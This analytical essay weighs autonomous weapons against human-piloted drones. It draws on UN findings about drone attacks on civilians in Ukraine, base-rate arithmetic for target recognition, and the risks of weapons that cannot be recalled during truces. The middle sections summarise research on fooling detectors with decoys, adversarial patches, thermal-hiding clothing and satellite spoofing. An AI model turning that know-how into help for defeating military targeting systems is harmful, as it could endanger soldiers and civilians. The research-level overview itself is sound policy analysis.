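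The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verified these casualties, visited towns near the front, and reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian FPV drones in the Kherson region. HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025) describes attacks on people feeding dogs, fishing or waiting for a bus. On 8 October 2024, a drone followed a 68-year-old man driving home with his wife after buying vegetables. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age, and raised his hands. The operator dropped a munition on him, and he survived with injuries. Other operators dropped munitions through the roof vents of public buses. Drones also attacked ambulances or first responders at least 29 times, although Ukrainian ambulances carry distinctive emblems.

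The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) went further and drew conclusions about intent. The commission examined more than 500 public videos for the report, which covers crimes in several regions, and established where 247 of them were filmed. Every type of drone used in the attacks it studied along the Dnipro River had a live-streaming camera, "leaving no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer, under a coordinated policy to drive civilians out.

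Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine have kept rising. The drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 580 in 2025, according to HRMMU figures in Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026). They killed 418 in the first half of 2026, up from 218 in the first half of 2025 (Reuters, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, 2026). June 2026 was the worst month of the war so far for such casualties (HRMMU, *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). In October short-range drones killed 68 people and injured 380, about a fifth of all civilian casualties that month, while long-range missiles and drones caused more than half (HRMMU, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026). In September the commission's chair said that Russian media and public forums were still publishing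 videos and texts that pointed to deliberate attacks (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, Babel, 2026).

These findings have gaps. Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89% of the casualties up to April 2025, and the other 11% occurred in occupied territory, where drones also hit buses and ambulances. HRMMU had no Ukrainian drone footage because none had been made public. The commission could not finish its inquiry into alleged Ukrainian attacks because it had no access to the area and Russia did not answer its questions. Both sides deny targeting civilians. The people who posted the videos also chose what to show.

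Still, the evidence is enough to show that live video and a human decision do not protect civilians by themselves. They let an operator recognise a civilian, but only if the operator tries to. Videos from Kherson show operators scanning large areas and then, in some cases, apparently attacking the first moving vehicle they saw. An operator who works like that exercises little more judgement than a program set to search for any vehicle.

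Machines would not take revenge or enjoy killing, but Arkin's remedy works only for armies that want to obey the rules. If the commission is right that the attacks followed a policy, the operators were doing what their commanders wanted, and the same commanders would choose the target profile. A drone programmed to strike every vehicle in a district would do so, and no operator could refuse the order or call off the strike at the last moment.

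The findings also don't show how well machines distinguish civilians, because humans chose these targets. They don't give an error rate for humans either. HRMMU counted the civilians whom drones killed or injured, but it could not count the drones launched or the times an operator saw a civilian and flew on. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether operators strike civilians in one attack out of ten or one out of a thousand, or what error rate a machine would have to beat.

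The sex of the victims does suggest a risk for software. About two-thirds of the civilian victims were men, compared with 50 to 55% for other weapons in the Kherson region. HRMMU thought the difference might reflect unverified assumptions that men were soldiers. A program trained on past strikes would learn the same assumption if every victim were labelled as a combatant. Such mislabelling is a real possibility. According to a local official, the Russians who killed a 71-year-old man with a drone posted the video and wrote that they had killed a Ukrainian soldier.

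### When real targets are rare

Even a good recognition program can be wrong about half of the objects it flags if there are few military objects in the place it searches. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. The program correctly flags 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises 9 correct alarms and about 10 wrong ones, because 1% of 990 is 9.9. A drone that dives at the first match has slightly more than a 50% chance of hitting something civilian.

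The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of objects that are military, s is the share of military objects that the program finds, and f is the share of civilian objects that it flags by mistake. With the same program, the result depends heavily on where the army sends it.

| Military objects per 1,000 | Correct alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
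|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

The top row is like a column of tanks on an empty steppe, and the bottom rows are like a road between two inhabited villages. A test range is likely to be closer to the top row, because testers put targets there for the drone to find. A manufacturer could therefore honestly report that its program was right 99% of the time in a trial, even if the same program would be wrong nine times out of ten over a village.

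The danger to civilians is greatest when there is no target at all. If a drone has a 1% chance of mistaking any civilian vehicle for a target and passes 100 of them on a road the enemy has already left, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, provided the errors are independent. An operator who finds nothing can bring the drone down in a field, but a drone on its own keeps searching until it runs out of fuel or time, and each new vehicle is another chance of a mistake.

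Designers can improve these odds by making the program more cautious. Suppose stricter settings cut wrong alarms to 0.05% of civilian objects but also make the program miss half of the military ones. Over the same 1,000 objects, it would raise 5 correct alarms and, on average, half a wrong one, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. Arkin's machine could work this way because it would have no need to protect itself and could let doubtful targets go. But the army would lose nearly half of its hits, and it bought the weapon to get more of them. Arkin's goal was harder, to outdo soldiers without any loss of military performance.

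A human check also improves the odds that a strike hits a military object. If an operator looks at all 19 alarms, accepts the correct ones and rejects nine-tenths of the wrong ones, the drones strike 9 military objects and 1 civilian one. The operator needs a link for this, though not necessarily live video.

A human operator who mistook 1% of civilian objects for military ones would face the same odds as the machine on the same road. But people can improve those odds, for instance by asking why a truck is there or by searching only where reconnaissance has reported the enemy. An army can give a machine part of this advantage by sending it only to areas where military objects are common and civilians are few. The percentages in the example are invented. Real false-alarm rates will vary with weather, camera and terrain, and an enemy can deliberately raise them by placing decoys.

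### Objections and replies

The arithmetic assumes that the camera could, in principle, tell a military truck from a civilian one, but often there is no visible difference. HRMMU found that uniformed soldiers on the Ukrainian side of the Kherson front sometimes used unmarked vehicles just like those civilians drive, and that Russian soldiers had used civilian clothes and cars. Whether such a vehicle is a lawful target depends on how it is being used, which a target profile based on shape does not capture. An operator may not know either, but can watch for a while or ask someone who knows.

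The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, answered such objections in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It argued that technology changes, so it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what today's technology cannot do, and asked whether the sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might also help weapons avoid civilians. The argument is fair when it comes to detecting people, and image recognition has improved enormously since 2016. But a car only needs to detect a pedestrian to avoid her, whereas a weapon also has to determine whether the person it has detected is a soldier, and better cameras help much less with that.

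Arkin's reply is that such weapons should be allowed only on specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone, where the rules are narrow enough to program. He also had high-intensity war between states in mind. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have admitted. He still considers it wrong because he thinks it fails to respect the people targeted, an objection that would remain even if the machines made few mistakes. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, also records moral objections of this kind from governments and religious leaders.

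Proportionality is the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program that recognises trucks does not determine whether a particular truck is carrying shells, or how much its loss would matter to the battle. The US responds that planners already use software to estimate harm to civilians before an attack. This works for a refinery, whose surroundings planners can study for days, but when a drone will search for an hour, they do not know which truck it will find or who will be standing next to it. The best a commander can do is judge the whole area in advance, assume the drone could strike anywhere in it, and choose a small warhead and a short search time.

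Surrender poses a problem mainly for weapons that target people. A soldier who raises his hands or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon has to detect that change through its camera. The case of the man near Antonivka who raised his hands shows that a human operator can see the gesture and attack anyway. That is a reason to punish the operator, and perhaps to doubt that people always offer the protection critics expect. But a drone that cannot recognise the gesture would attack every time, whatever its owners intended. An army can avoid much of this problem by restricting the target profile to tanks, radars and other heavy equipment, although a crew may still be climbing out of a tank when the drone arrives.

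A weapon that makes fewer mistakes could still harm more civilians in total if it makes attacking easier and so more frequent. Suppose 100 attacks with an older weapon harm 20 civilians, and a new weapon halves the harm per attack. The new weapon harms 10 civilians in 100 attacks, but 30 in 300. If the army more than doubles its attacks, it harms more civilians than before.

In some months of the war in Ukraine, small, precise drones have caused more civilian casualties than missiles, artillery or aerial bombs. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) attributes their spread on both sides to low cost and accuracy, and notes that Ukraine went from buying thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2024. Low cost alone cannot explain the toll, since most of the victims died in Russian attacks, many of them apparently deliberate. But it let Russian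 units use drones against cyclists and cars, which few armies would attack with a missile. Drones that chose their own targets would also no longer be limited by the number of trained pilots.

Supporters can answer that extra attacks may also replace heavier weapons or end a battle sooner, and that an army can limit how many drones it launches and where. Both are possible. CNA's standard of judging by results would account for the extra attacks if it counted all the civilians harmed over a campaign, since a rate per attack doesn't reflect growth in the number of attacks.

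### Has anyone measured it?

No published field comparison appears to show whether weapons that choose their own targets harm fewer civilians than weapons that people control. Arkin used a simulation and a survey of soldiers, and the US paper compared guided weapons with unguided ones. Reports of autonomous strikes in Ukraine describe single incidents, and those of fatal strikes do not include a count of the civilians whom the drones passed over or mistook for soldiers. Claims that these weapons would make fewer errors than people, or more, are therefore predictions.

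Armies could test this by running the recognition software on a piloted drone, where it would receive the same video as the operator and record each object it would have struck, but have no control over the weapon. Investigators could then compare its choices with the operator's and, where reconnaissance or later evidence allows, with what the object turned out to be. The trial would have to include roads and villages with few or no military targets, and record the objects that both the operator and the software left alone. It would also need independent reviewers, because if an army labels everyone its operators killed as a combatant, the trial would measure only whether the software matches the operators' choices.

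## How easily can an enemy deceive a weapon that nobody is watching?

The error rates in the last section's examples were for a drone that nobody was trying to mislead. In a war, an army that expects drones to hunt for its trucks will hide the trucks, set up fake ones, or try to send the drones somewhere else. Soldiers have always used such tricks, and other soldiers have often fallen for them, so the useful comparison is between software that searches alone and a person looking through the same camera.

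### From an image to a strike

The recognition program on such a drone is typically a neural network that its makers train on many labelled pictures. It processes one camera image at a time and draws boxes around possible objects. For each box it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for every class it has learned, say 0.74 for "truck", 0.15 for "tank" and 0.03 for "bus". The program reports an object only if its score reaches a threshold set by the designers. With a threshold of 0.7, it reports a truck here, but if a cloud darkens the scene and the score falls to 0.66, it reports nothing. A drone operating alone then attacks a reported object if its class is in the drone's target profile.

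A program with no class for "wooden model of a truck" will give a convincing model a high truck score, and no step in its calculation considers why a truck would be standing alone in an open field.

An enemy can deceive the weapon with a decoy, which raises a worthless object's score above the threshold for attack, or with camouflage, which keeps a valuable object's score below it. No single threshold protects against both. Zhu, Huang and colleagues found this when they tested clothing that hides people from software reading thermal images (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling*, 2026).

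Disguise is a variant of camouflage that makes a military vehicle look civilian, like the unmarked cars that soldiers used near Kherson. Adversarial patterns are a newer way to deceive a weapon. Neural networks rely partly on details of colour and texture that people hardly notice, so someone with a copy of the network can use a computer to search for a printed pattern that lowers a vehicle's score, even though a person would still see the vehicle. The 2025 review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* describes earlier work that used a simulator to design such camouflage for whole vehicles. An army that launches thousands of drones will lose some of them intact, which could give the enemy copies of the network to study.

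### False positions

Spoofing can cause a wrong strike even if the recognition program works perfectly. Suppose planners check a square four kilometres on a side for villages, then allow a drone to search it. If false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by three kilometres along one side, only a quarter of the ground it searches lies inside the square, and nobody has checked the other 12 square kilometres. The drone may correctly recognise a truck there and hit it, but the truck may belong to a farmer.

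An enemy who deceives a drone about its position undermines one of the main protections for civilians, the commander's check of the search area before launch. The drone can stay within a stored boundary or out of a no-strike zone only as accurately as it knows where it is.

Drones built for heavy jamming may be harder than others to mislead with false satellite signals. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images doesn't need satellite signals, and one that uses both methods can reject a satellite position that doesn't match the view below. Cheaper models that rely on satellites alone can't make this check. It is also hard to tell afterwards why a drone went off course, because a spoofed drone and one with a faulty compass may crash in the same place.

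### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days. The dispute about what they hit is the best-documented case of decoys and inflated claims. People flew the aircraft and chose the targets. Just after the war, American officials claimed the aircraft had hit about 120 tanks and 220 armoured personnel carriers, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian historian responds to Pentagon report*. NATO then sent investigators, whose results are in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament.

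| | Claimed just after the war | NATO's assessment, September 1999 | Destroyed vehicles found on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 26, of which 14 were tanks |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 |

NATO counted about 3.6 times as many successful strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns as physical evidence confirmed, and nearly 13 times as many on personnel carriers. It based the remaining strikes on other sources, and a damaged vehicle could count as a successful strike without leaving a wreck.

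Decoys explain only part of the gap. According to The Independent, 19 of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns were duplicates, nine had hit decoys and 60 could not be confirmed. On those figures, between 5% and 38% of the strikes hit decoys, the higher figure assuming that every unconfirmed strike did. NATO argued that Serbian troops had removed many damaged vehicles, which armies normally do after a battle.

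Critics thought even the revised figures were too high. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, cited a Newsweek report that US Air Force investigators had recorded only 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had "confirmed". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replied that Newsweek had a working draft from one part of the investigation. The same magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* dated the draft to early August 1999, before NATO's final count. The number of hits remains uncertain, but nobody in the dispute defended the first claims about tanks.

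The decoys were often crude. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many tanks NATO had supposedly damaged were wood draped with plastic sheeting. Some pilots were bombing from about 15,000 feet, where it is hard to tell timber from steel. A small drone gets much closer, so its operator may be harder to fool with the same decoy today than the pilots over Kosovo were.

More recent evidence from Ukraine suggests that a closer camera isn't always enough. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the copies and passed on their positions, so people had a chance to study the pictures before anyone fired. The count came from the Ukrainian side, which had an interest in advertising it. Russia also uses disguise, such as repainting its bombers.

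### Marines in a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story of people outwitting a recognition system in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A team from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with a group of US Marines, improving a system that detected people. According to Business Insider's retelling, eight Marines then tried to touch the robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle, without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another carried branches from a fir tree. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) says the Marines got past it easily.

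*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, an article in Task & Purpose, describes a prototype from DARPA's Squad X programme, which aimed to help infantry squads notice what was around them. The Marines giggled inside the box, which even a bored sentry would probably have noticed, but the system did not detect them. It had trained on these Marines for less than a week, and one afternoon's game is weak evidence of the error rate of a drone in 2026. But the Marines fooled it without a copy of the network or any knowledge of programming. They guessed that it had learned what walking people looked like, so they made sure they didn't look like walking people.

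### What tests of misleading patterns found in 2026

Adversarial patterns that work in the laboratory can lose most of their effect outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a detector trained to find cars from above. When they inserted adversarial patterns into the images by computer, the detector's accuracy fell from 56% to between 6 and 11%. Random patterns cut it to between 20 and 40%, so part of the drop came simply from covering some of the scene.

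They then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. Over about 7,350 frames, the cars kept between 20 and 75% of their normal confidence score, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern lay. A car that normally scores 0.9 would therefore score between 0.18 and 0.67, which could hide it from a program with a threshold of 0.7 but not always from one with a threshold of 0.5. Woo and Lee had full access to the detector, a 2018 design, so an enemy facing unfamiliar software would probably do worse.

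Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got a weaker result. They put printed decals on two model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the altitudes of their simulation, the detector never lost the vehicle. Such a small test can't show that the decals are harmless. If the true success rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 failures in a row, because

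(1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05

and the simulation had predicted a rate of 12.1%. The test therefore rules out a highly reliable decal, but not an occasionally useful one.

In the simulation, the decals succeeded against a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in 4% from 50 to 63 metres, because fine patterns blur with distance. A drone that picks its target from several hundred metres away through a similar camera would therefore choose before the pattern had much effect. At 25 metres a second, it would cross the last 30 metres in about a second.

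Zhu and colleagues tested clothing designed to hide people from a thermal detector. Eight volunteers wore either this clothing or ordinary clothes, three to seven metres from a thermal camera. The detector missed people wearing the special clothing in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 7% and 8% for people in ordinary clothes. The effect faded quickly beyond eight metres. The miss rate was 50% or lower with several detectors that the clothing was not designed to fool, and 19% with one of them. A diving drone covers eight metres in a third of a second, so the clothing would be more useful against a robot guarding a gate.

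The largest drops in detection accuracy come from changing the image data directly. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, cut one thermal detector's accuracy score from 81.6 to between 8 and 13 with small changes to the pixels. An enemy on the ground can't alter the pixels inside an opponent's drone, so these drops are an upper limit. For now, wooden decoy tanks are probably a greater threat to unwatched weapons than stickers designed to fool the detector.

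### How deception changes the odds

These pattern tests all concern hiding a real object. Hiding tends to waste the drone's time, but it can also endanger civilians, because a drone that misses the real truck keeps searching. In another invented example, a drone uses the program from the last section, which flags 90% of military objects and 1% of civilian ones. It flies over 10 military and 990 civilian objects and strikes the first match. The enemy might hide its vehicles so well that the program finds only 20% of them, put out 40 decoys that the program flags as often as it would flag real vehicles, or do both.

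| What the enemy does | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Decoys flagged | Chance that the strike hits something civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 10 | 0 | 52% |
| Hides its vehicles | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| Adds 40 decoys | 9 | 10 | 36 | 18% |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 36 | 21% |

In this example, decoys in empty fields protect civilians because they absorb drones that would otherwise have hit a farmer's truck, while good camouflage increases the danger to civilians. The effect of decoys depends on where they stand, since one beside a house can attract a drone that kills the family inside.

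### A wasted weapon, a wrong victim, a political incident

The mildest harm a decoy can do is waste a weapon, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what each costs. A wooden launcher costs far less than a cruise missile. It may cost more than a $500 drone, but it is still worth building if it saves a real launcher. Decoys also deprive the attacker of information. In Kosovo, false reports of hits made the enemy look weaker than it was. A drone out of contact sends no report, so its owner may not learn that it hit a decoy until somebody flies over the site.

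A decoy in the wrong place, a false position or successful hiding can lead to a strike on civilians or a protected site, such as a hospital. The attacker's response to disguise can do the same. If the enemy moves its soldiers in ordinary cars, a weapon limited to military trucks will not find them, and a commander may be tempted to add ordinary cars to its target profile. Every family car in the area would then match the profile. The enemy shares the blame for the disguise, but the weapon would be following its owner's instructions.

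Writers on autonomous weapons say much less about strikes that one side provokes on purpose to cause a political incident. In these cases the deceiver wants the world to see the weapon hit something, such as an aid depot, a consulate or a neutral state's border post. The deceiver might place an object that fits the target profile nearby, or feed the drone a false position that carries it across a frontier. A target profile describes a shape or a signal, not which state or organisation owns the building next door.

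Preventing this harm also requires much greater resistance to deception, because a decoy must work repeatedly to waste an enemy's arsenal but only once to cause an incident. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%. A weapon that resists deception 98% of the time may therefore be excellent for ordinary combat but still be a liability near an embassy.

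The government that launched the weapon would then have to explain the strike with little evidence, perhaps without any video. It could not easily prove that it had been deceived, and it could not rule out a malfunction. A government that had hit the consulate deliberately or carelessly could also blame enemy deception, and nobody could readily refute the claim.

This argument rests mostly on reasoning, since no confirmed case of such a provocation seems to be public. A deceiver also risks exposure if investigators find the remains of the decoy. Incidents also happen under human control. During the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for another building, and killed three Chinese journalists. No one had deceived the planners, and Washington could explain step by step how people had made the mistake, but many in China did not believe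 the explanation. Presumably even fewer people would be persuaded by an explanation that the drone had been out of contact.

### What an operator adds

Supervision should help most against adversarial patterns, because they exploit the way a network processes an image. According to *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on camouflage clothing against drones, people notice such patterns easily. An operator would still recognise a truck covered in garish patches, and would find it suspicious. Zhu and colleagues labelled the people in their thermal images by hand, including those that the software missed, although they knew that somebody was there. The advantage may shrink, since the purpose of *VFACamou* is to make patterns that also blend into their surroundings.

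A false satellite signal doesn't change the camera's video, so an operator can also catch a false position if the video shows a village where the map shows a forest. The Marines' box would have been unlikely to fool a person who saw it slide across a road.

Good physical decoys are harder to detect, even for people. The wooden launchers fooled both NATO pilots and Russian crews. An operator who sees a launcher for five seconds may do no better than the software. The operator's advantage comes from context and the freedom to doubt. Real launchers usually have crews, tyre tracks and supply vehicles, and seldom stand in the open for three days. An operator who notices that something is missing can circle, ask a reconnaissance unit for an older picture, or look for another target. Software can do some of this if its makers planned for it.

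People also notice when an enemy repeats a trick. In an article for NDU Press (2019), a NATO pilot who flew over Kosovo recalled seeing decoys multiply as the war went on. Once a crew has bombed two tanks that didn't burn, it can warn the next crew the same evening. If a hundred drones carry the same program, a decoy that works on one will probably work on most of them, because the program doesn't change from one strike to the next.

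Jamming stops an operator from taking a second look, asking a colleague or calling off the attack while the weapon is in flight. Planners can still compare reconnaissance pictures before launch and take a decoy's location out of the search area. Terminal homing keeps more of the human checks, because the operator examines the object and marks it before the link fails. The loss is greatest for a drone that selects its own target, because nobody has ever looked at the object.

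All of this assumes that the operator has time, a clear picture and the will to look closely, which some Russian operators near Kherson apparently lacked.

### Retraining and extra sensors

Supporters of autonomy can reply that software learns too, and that an army can update every drone at once. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, give this some support. They used image-generating software to add camouflage to 360 training pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On real photographs, the extra training raised the detector's accuracy by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for those under netting. For multispectral camouflage, which also conceals heat, the gain was 4.4 points, and only after the researchers had adapted the image generator with real examples. The photographs were mostly close-ups from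 the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to find but their types were hard to tell apart. A drone that searches from the air has the harder job of finding them.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a detector to resist adversarial patterns using fewer than 1,000 labelled images. Under attack, their method raised the detector's confidence by up to 0.32 over the best existing defences, while keeping it above 0.90 on normal images, and tests with printed patterns confirmed the gain. Their main experiments used a fixed camera above a street. They note that every site has its own camera angle, height and light, so each needs newly labelled images. A drone crosses many sites in one flight. Public military images are also scarce, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), although an army at war collects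 its own.

Hardening an army's drones against a rare attack may also make them less accurate in everyday conditions. The best training method that Zhao and colleagues tried raised their thermal detector's score under attack from between 8 and 13 to between 67 and 71. But the detector's score fell from 81.6 to 73.9 on normal images and from 57.3 to 52.4 on blurred images, which a moving drone often produces.

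A second sensor helps because a decoy then has to fool both. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that patterns that fool ordinary cameras do not carry over directly to thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light. Suppose a wooden tank fools the ordinary camera 90% of the time and the thermal camera 30% of the time. If the errors are independent and the drone attacks only when both cameras detect a tank, the decoy succeeds 27% of the time. A real tank that each camera detects 90% of the time is attacked 81% of the time, so the army gives up about a tenth of its hits to avoid most of the decoys. The enemy can respond by putting a heater in the decoy, and the second camera adds cost and weight to a weapon that armies want to be cheap.

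Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the trick and collecting pictures of it. Operators with a video link do this routinely, because they watch the drone hit the wooden tank. When the drone is out of contact, the army needs another aircraft, a patrol or a captured document to discover the trick, and until then it keeps launching drones with the old program.

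## What is lost when a weapon cannot be called back?

An army that discovers a new decoy can stop launching drones at once, but it can recall those already in the air only if they have a link. Without one, they will keep searching with the old program until they strike something or run out of fuel. The army has the same problem if it learns after launch of a truce, a column of refugees on the road or an advance by its own troops.

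### Three orders and the links they need

Recall means ordering a launched weapon to return, stand down or destroy itself. An abort cancels an attack already under way, after which the weapon may look for another target. Retargeting sends the weapon to a different target. These orders need different amounts of communication, and a few limits built into the weapon need none.

| | What has to reach the weapon | What has to come back |
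|---|---|---|
| Recall | One short order | Nothing, though an acknowledgement helps |
| Abort | One short order, within seconds | A view of the attack, from the weapon or another observer |
| Retargeting | New coordinates, or a mark on a camera image | Usually video, position and remaining fuel |
| Timer, boundary or fuel limit | Nothing | Nothing |

A one-way signal is enough to recall drones when a truce begins, because the commander doesn't need to see what each drone's camera shows. But unless the drones acknowledge the signal, the commander can't assure the other side that they have stopped.

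An abort order is a short message, but somebody has to notice, for example, a bus beside the target truck and send the order before impact. The laws of war require attackers to cancel an attack once they learn that its target is not lawful. Learning this in time normally takes live video from the weapon, and so a two-way link, although a second drone or a soldier with a view of the road could also give the warning. Retargeting demands the most communication. New coordinates can be sent over a one-way link, but an operator who wants the drone to hit a particular truck in its camera image has to see the image first.

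A timer, a geographic boundary or an empty fuel tank ends an attack without a communications link. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. An army can set limits on time and geography before launch, and an enemy can't jam a clock inside the drone. But without a link, nobody can shorten the time limit if circumstances change. If a truce begins one hour into a drone's six-hour search, the drone will keep searching for targets for another five hours.

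### How quickly a decision goes out of date

Suppose that 5% of an army's targets cease to be valid each hour. A truck drives off, a crew surrenders, or a headquarters moves out of a house and a family moves back in. If the rate is constant, the share of decisions that are out of date after t hours in flight is

1 − 0.95ᵗ

This gives under 1% for a ten-minute flight and about 26% for a six-hour one. The table adds a faster rate, which is also invented but may be closer to the truth for trucks on a busy supply road.

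| Time in flight | 5% of targets lapse each hour | 50% lapse each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.9% | 11% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 98% |
| 9 hours | 37% | over 99% |

An army that wanted fewer than 1% of its strikes to rest on an outdated decision would have to keep flights below about 12 minutes if targets lapsed at the slower rate, and below one minute at the faster one. For a refinery, the rate is close to zero, so flight time hardly matters. An average hourly rate doesn't account for targets lapsing all at once, as they do when a truce begins.

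The calculation fits a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates. A drone that selects its own target attacks what its camera detects at the time, so it won't dive at a lay-by that the truck left an hour ago. Supporters can fairly count this as an advantage over a missile aimed at an old position. But the decision to send the drone can still become outdated. The commander judged that the area held enemy trucks and few civilians, that friendly troops would stay out of it, and that the war would still be going on. A picture of a truck does not show whether any of this is still true.

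Recall helps only if someone learns that circumstances have changed and the order reaches the drone. If headquarters learns of the change in half of the cases, and the signal gets through in 60% of those, recall prevents 30% of the outdated strikes, and the six-hour figure falls from about 26% to about 19%. The gain is larger for a truce, because headquarters always hears about it.

Paul Scharre, the analyst who told the story of the Marines and the box, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. With no contact, nobody can correct the weapon until it has finished. He compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out how it behaved only after coming home. At worst, an autonomous weapon would attack the wrong targets until its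 ammunition ran out, and every other weapon of the same type might fail in the same way.

A single-use drone has only one warhead, so the danger comes from launching many drones with the same fault. Suppose an army launches 200 drones with a faulty target profile, the drones strike at an even rate over six hours, and a patrol reports the fault after the first hour. A recall order that immediately reached all the remaining drones would limit the strikes to about 33, but if it reached none, all 200 would strike. Scharre reasoned from how complex systems fail rather than from a record of such accidents, since he thought in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet.

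### Truces

On 19 April 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a 30-hour Easter truce in Ukraine, to begin at 18:00 that day. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had detected Russian attack drones at 17:15, which he took as a sign of Putin's real attitude. But a Shahed-type drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so one that had just crossed the border could still have been flying towards a distant city hours after the truce began, whether or not Moscow meant to keep it. Each side accused the other of violations at the front, although Zelensky said that no air-raid alerts had sounded on Easter Sunday.

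Donald Trump announced the June 2025 truce between Israel and Iran about six hours before it was due to start, so that both sides could finish missions in progress. An Iranian ballistic missile reaches Israel in about 12 minutes, but six hours was barely enough for a Shahed-type drone, which needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres. Some hours into the truce, Israel accused Iran of firing two more missiles, which Iran denied, and sent aircraft to retaliate. Trump publicly demanded that Israel bring its pilots home. Israel hit a radar site near Tehran and called off the rest of the attack after Trump spoke to Prime Minister Netanyahu.

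Israel could do this because its aircraft had crews and working radios. If it had sent drones that nobody could reach, Trump's call would have come too late, and the truce might well have collapsed on its first day.

Neither case shows an unreachable weapon striking after a truce, and such a strike would be hard to identify. Investigators would need to know when the weapon was launched as well as when it hit, and usually only the side that launched it has a full record of the launch time. Flight time can sometimes help, because a ballistic missile that lands three hours into a truce must have been launched after the truce began, while a slow drone could have been launched before it.

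Weapons that can fly for hours make short-notice truces difficult. The owner of a weapon like the Harpy, which can fly for nine hours, would have to stop launching nine hours before the truce or set each weapon's timer to expire before the truce starts. Neither is possible if leaders agree at noon to stop shooting at one o'clock.

Mines raise a similar problem because they also wait for a target with nobody in control, and states have written rules for them. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva has a 1996 protocol that requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Neither rule covers a drone in flight, but the 1907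 rule could be a model for a drone stand-down rule because it sets a time limit and doesn't rely on a signal.

### When governments are trying not to escalate

In a crisis, unlike a truce, neither government knows whether the other wants to stop, and holding back is one way to show it. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird of the American research organisation RAND, argues that autonomous weapons could spoil such signals. If their makers program them to exploit every opening, they might respond to an enemy's pause by attacking harder. Also, if a government announces a pause but its drones are out of contact and keep striking, the other side will probably conclude that the announcement was a trick.

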